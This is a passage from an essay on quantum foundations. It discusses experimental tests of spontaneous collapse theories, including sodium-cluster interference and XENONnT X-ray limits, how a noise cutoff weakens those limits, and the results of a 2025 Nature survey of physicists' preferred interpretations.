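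Collapse theories can be tested because they make predictions of their own. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986 that each particle collapses to within about 100 nanometres roughly once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A visible object with 10²³ particles would then collapse about ten million times a second. In a later version, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), the collapse is gradual.

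One way to test such theories is to look for interference in larger objects. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, sent clusters of 5,000 to 10,000 sodium atoms through three gratings made of ultraviolet light. The clusters formed a striped pattern. Stripes alone would have been weak evidence of interference, because particles following classical paths can also produce them, so the team varied the laser power of the middle grating. The contrast of the stripes changed as quantum mechanics predicts and differed clearly from the classical prediction. Clusters several times heavier gave much sharper stripes but a weaker test, because the two predictions are nearly the same at that mass.

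Pedalino and colleagues used Bayesian updating to determine which modifications of quantum mechanics their data excluded, and beat the previous record by a factor of ten. But the experiment could not have tested the original collapse values. In CSL with those values, a cluster had less than a one in ten million chance of collapsing during its 12-millisecond flight. The experiment would have detected collapses if they were about a billion times as frequent.

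X-rays provide a more sensitive test. Random collapses would jostle charged particles and make them emit X-rays. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, looked for this radiation in a tank of liquid xenon under the Gran Sasso mountain and found no significant excess. In CSL, the strength of the radiation depends on the collapse rate divided by the square of the collapse distance. The original values of these parameters give a ratio of 0.01 per second per square metre, which is above the new upper limit of 0.003. They disagree with the best fit by 9.1 sigma.

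The claim that those values are wrong has therefore passed a severe test, given two auxiliary hypotheses. One concerns the xenon atom, where the radiation from electrons and protons partly cancels because their charges are opposite. Aprile and colleagues found that reasonable changes to their model of the atom altered the CSL limit by only about 7 percent. Manti, Bortolotti and colleagues later derived a more general calculation of this effect in *Atomic correlation effects in collapse-induced spontaneous radiation* (2026).

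The other auxiliary hypothesis matters far more. It is that the random disturbance behind the collapses is "white", meaning equally strong at all frequencies. If the disturbance weakens above some cutoff energy E_c, the radiation at energy E is multiplied by

E_c² / (E_c² + E²).

With a cutoff of 0.1 keV, the radiation at 10 keV falls to a ten-thousandth of its value without one. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) calculates how a cutoff changes the limit on the Diósi–Penrose model, which attributes collapse to gravity and predicts more radiation for shorter smoothing lengths. The xenon data rule out lengths below about 0.5 nanometres if the disturbance is white, but only those below about 0.00001 nanometres if it has a cutoff.

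Duhem's problem arises again here, because a defender of collapse could keep lowering the cutoff. They could do so only to a point, since collapse that is too weak would no longer solve the measurement problem. Physicists commonly require that a barely visible object collapse within about 10 milliseconds, roughly the time resolution of the human eye. Experiments can therefore gradually rule out the remaining collapse strengths, which are weak enough to have escaped detection but strong enough to solve the measurement problem.

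Ruling out collapse theories would not decide between the remaining theories. Suppose a physicist assigns a probability of 40 percent to many-worlds, 40 percent to pilot-wave theory and 20 percent to collapse theories. If experiments then rule out collapse theories that account for half of that 20 percent, the probabilities become about 44, 44 and 11 percent, and the odds between many-worlds and pilot-wave theory are still even.

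### What physicists believe

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, the journal *Nature* asked more than 15,000 researchers by email, as well as people at an anniversary meeting, which interpretation they thought best. Gibney reports the 1,101 answers.

| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Epistemic (the quantum state represents information) | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
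| Pilot-wave theory | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | 4% |
| Other answers | 17% |

Only about 7 percent of the people *Nature* contacted replied, so the shares may not represent physicists as a whole. The survey also wrongly grouped many-worlds with consistent histories, an interpretation without branching worlds, so the 15 percent may be slightly too high.

Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others considered it adequate, a useful tool or just the best they knew of. Many may never have needed to choose, since the Copenhagen rules are enough for laboratory work. Among those who had done research in philosophy or quantum foundations, only 20 percent chose Copenhagen. Respondents also disagreed about whether there was a fact of the matter. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics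 Says about Reality* reports that when *Nature* asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits in a double-slit experiment, 31 percent said yes, 14 percent said no and 48 percent called the question meaningless.

If simplicity favoured many-worlds by a thousand to one, most of these physicists would be badly mistaken. Their doubt is easier to defend if the size of that advantage depends on the language used to describe the theories and on an unresolved argument about probability. About 58 percent expected experiments to help decide between the viable approaches. That is a reasonable hope for collapse theories, but experiments can distinguish many-worlds from pilot-wave theory only if someone finds a prediction on which they differ.
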